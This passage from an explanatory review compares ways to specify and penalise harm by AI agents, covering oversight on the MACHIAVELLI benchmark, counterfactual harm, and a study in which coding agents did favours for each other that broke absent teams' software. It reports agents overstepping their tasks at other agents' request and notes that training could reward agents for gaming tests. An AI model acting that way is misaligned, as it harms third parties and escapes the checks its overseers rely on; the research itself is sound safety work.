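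They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or killing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each action's usefulness, while five overseers running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the action for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In one game, the violation rate was 21.5% without the overseers and 10.9% with them when the target was 10%, while the average reward fell from 54 to 49. Always taking the safest action gave a reward of 35.

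This test relied on value judgments in several places. Overman and Bayati chose the five overseers' concerns. The benchmark's creators had defined 13 types of violation, which another copy of Sonnet used to label the actions. The default was whichever action had the fewest violations.

A target rate for harmful steps does not account for how much harm each step does. In a separate comparison, two agents crossed a grid where wildlife was common in summer and scarce in winter. One had a fixed penalty and the other had the adjustable one, and both harmed some wildlife on about 23% of steps. The agent with the adjustable penalty earned more reward, 70 compared with 62. But in a pair of sample runs, one for each season, it did 116 units of harm in total, compared with 107 for the other agent. The penalty adjusts based on whether a step harms any wildlife, regardless of how much. It also adjusts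 only after the harm, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### What would have happened otherwise

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm as how much worse off someone is than the same person would have been under a default action. If $U$ is the value of an outcome, then

$$\text{harm}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\;U_{\text{default}}-U_{\text{actual}}\big)\big]$$

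The AI then maximises $U$ minus $\lambda$ times the harm. Because the formula leaves out cases where the person ends up better off, benefits to one patient can't cancel out harm to another.

Richens and colleagues' main example involves a disease from which half of untreated patients recover. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover. But if half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have recovered untreated, then 10% of all patients die from a treatment they would have lived without. Their objective favours the first treatment for any positive $\lambda$.

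No measure calculated only from the outcomes of interventions can make this distinction. The choice between the two treatments carries zero bits of information flow, and comparing either with no treatment gives 0.28 bits. Adding the judgement that death is bad doesn't help, because both treatments have the same death rate.

The extra information is hard to get, since nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. A trial would show only that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated ones recover. Given only those figures, the second treatment could kill up to 20% of the patients who take it, all of whom would have lived without it, or it could kill none. Narrowing the range requires knowledge of how the treatment works. Richens and colleagues applied their method to a statistical model of drug doses and found doses that were much less harmful without being less effective.

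### Penalizing harmful favours

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested a direct penalty on harm to others. Two AI agents worked on separate programming tasks in shared code. One sometimes needed a change to a file that the other owned, and the reviewer who normally approved such changes was unavailable. The owner could make the change itself, and in about half of the tasks the other agent asked the owner directly. The experimenters hadn't told the owner to help, and it earned no points for doing so.

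In these tests, the obvious change broke software belonging to a team that wasn't present, but a safe alternative always existed. In one case, an agent needed a page limit of 1,000 instead of 100. The owner could raise the limit for everyone, which broke another team's service, or add a separate limit for that agent. The two edits are about the same length, so counting bits would give little reason to prefer the safe one.

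Under the penalty, both agents lost 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed. The penalty reduced the share of tasks with a favour from 77.5% to 70.5%, but it also reduced the share of favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. For every 100 tasks, harmful favours fell from 34 to 17 and harmless ones rose from about 44 to 54.

Penalized agents also saw a record of the points they had lost, so some of the improvement may have come from that information. Choudhury and colleagues did not penalize other agents but told them which earlier changes had broken which tests. These agents did favours on 87% of tasks, and only 20.7% of those favours were harmful. Both groups learned about harm only through tests written in advance.

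### What each approach must be told

The approaches differ in what people have to specify and in what they can then miss.

| Approach | What somebody must supply | An example of harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Losses for outcomes, as in g-leakage | How bad each outcome is | An outcome with the wrong loss |
| Semantic information | Whose survival counts | Fraud that leaves its victims alive |
| Individual power | A list of goals and a model of how people pursue them | The loss of something not on the list |
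| Attainable utility preservation | Auxiliary goals and a default action | A cold night that leaves the AI's options unchanged |
| Calibrated oversight | Overseers' criteria, a measure of loss and a safe default | A first catastrophe, before $\lambda$ has risen |
| Counterfactual harm | The value of each outcome, a default and a causal model | A death the AI could have prevented, if the default is to do nothing |
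| Penalty for failed tests | Tests of other people's systems | Damage that no test covers |

Random auxiliary goals require the least judgement but have the weakest connection to harm. Listing the goals for individual power takes more judgement, because if a goal is left out, the measure can miss its loss. A default that looks neutral can still have moral consequences, as the last column shows for counterfactual harm.

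### Can anyone specify harm completely?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that every specification will miss something. Let $O$ be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and $S$ the information in an AI's specification. Young's central claim is that

$$I(O;S)<H(O)$$

so some uncertainty about what is harmful always remains. The argument is that the truth about harm lies outside the specification and must therefore contain something the specification lacks.

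That step doesn't follow from information theory, because something outside a record can still be fully recorded in it. The bystander's notebook described earlier is separate from the agent, yet it contains all the information about the agent's actions. To reach the conclusion, Young must also assume that no specification can settle every question about harm, which is close to the conclusion itself.

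Young also proposes the ratio $I(O;S)/H(O)$ as a measure of safety, with higher values meaning a better aligned AI. If people's labels for 1,000 medical cases had an entropy of 0.8 bits and the AI's predictions captured 0.4 bits, the ratio would be one half. But a specification that labelled every harmful case harmless and every harmless case harmful would get a perfect ratio of 1, because the ratio, like the information-flow measures, is unchanged by relabelling. It also gives no extra weight to the worst cases.

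The case is stronger where it rests on disagreement about what "harm" means. Young uses the example of a hospital that can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. More data about the patients, or even perfect predictions of who would recover, wouldn't settle which choice does less harm, because people can agree on all the medical facts and still disagree about how to compare the injuries.

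One reply is that doctors have always worked without a complete definition of harm. Young accepts that this shows people can work with imperfect definitions, but answers that AI operates faster, at a larger scale and across every kind of activity, without being grounded in human values. Those differences are a good reason not to rely on one specification everywhere, but they don't show that an incomplete specification is useless. Young also recommends designing AI to operate safely despite the gaps.

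The favours experiment partly supports the reply. Penalizing failures in tests of a few other teams' software halved the number of harmful favours, even though such tests are far from a complete account of harm. However, the agents only read about the penalty in their instructions, and Choudhury and colleagues didn't train them against it. Training would reward an agent for finding damage that the tests don't cover.

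A partial specification probably also leaves out more for some kinds of harm than for others. Young suggests that physical harm may be easier to specify than psychological harm. People mostly agree that an AI running drug pumps shouldn't give a fatal overdose, and a designer can check the dose before the pump delivers it. They are more likely to disagree about whether a chatbot that comforts a lonely person every night is harming that person.
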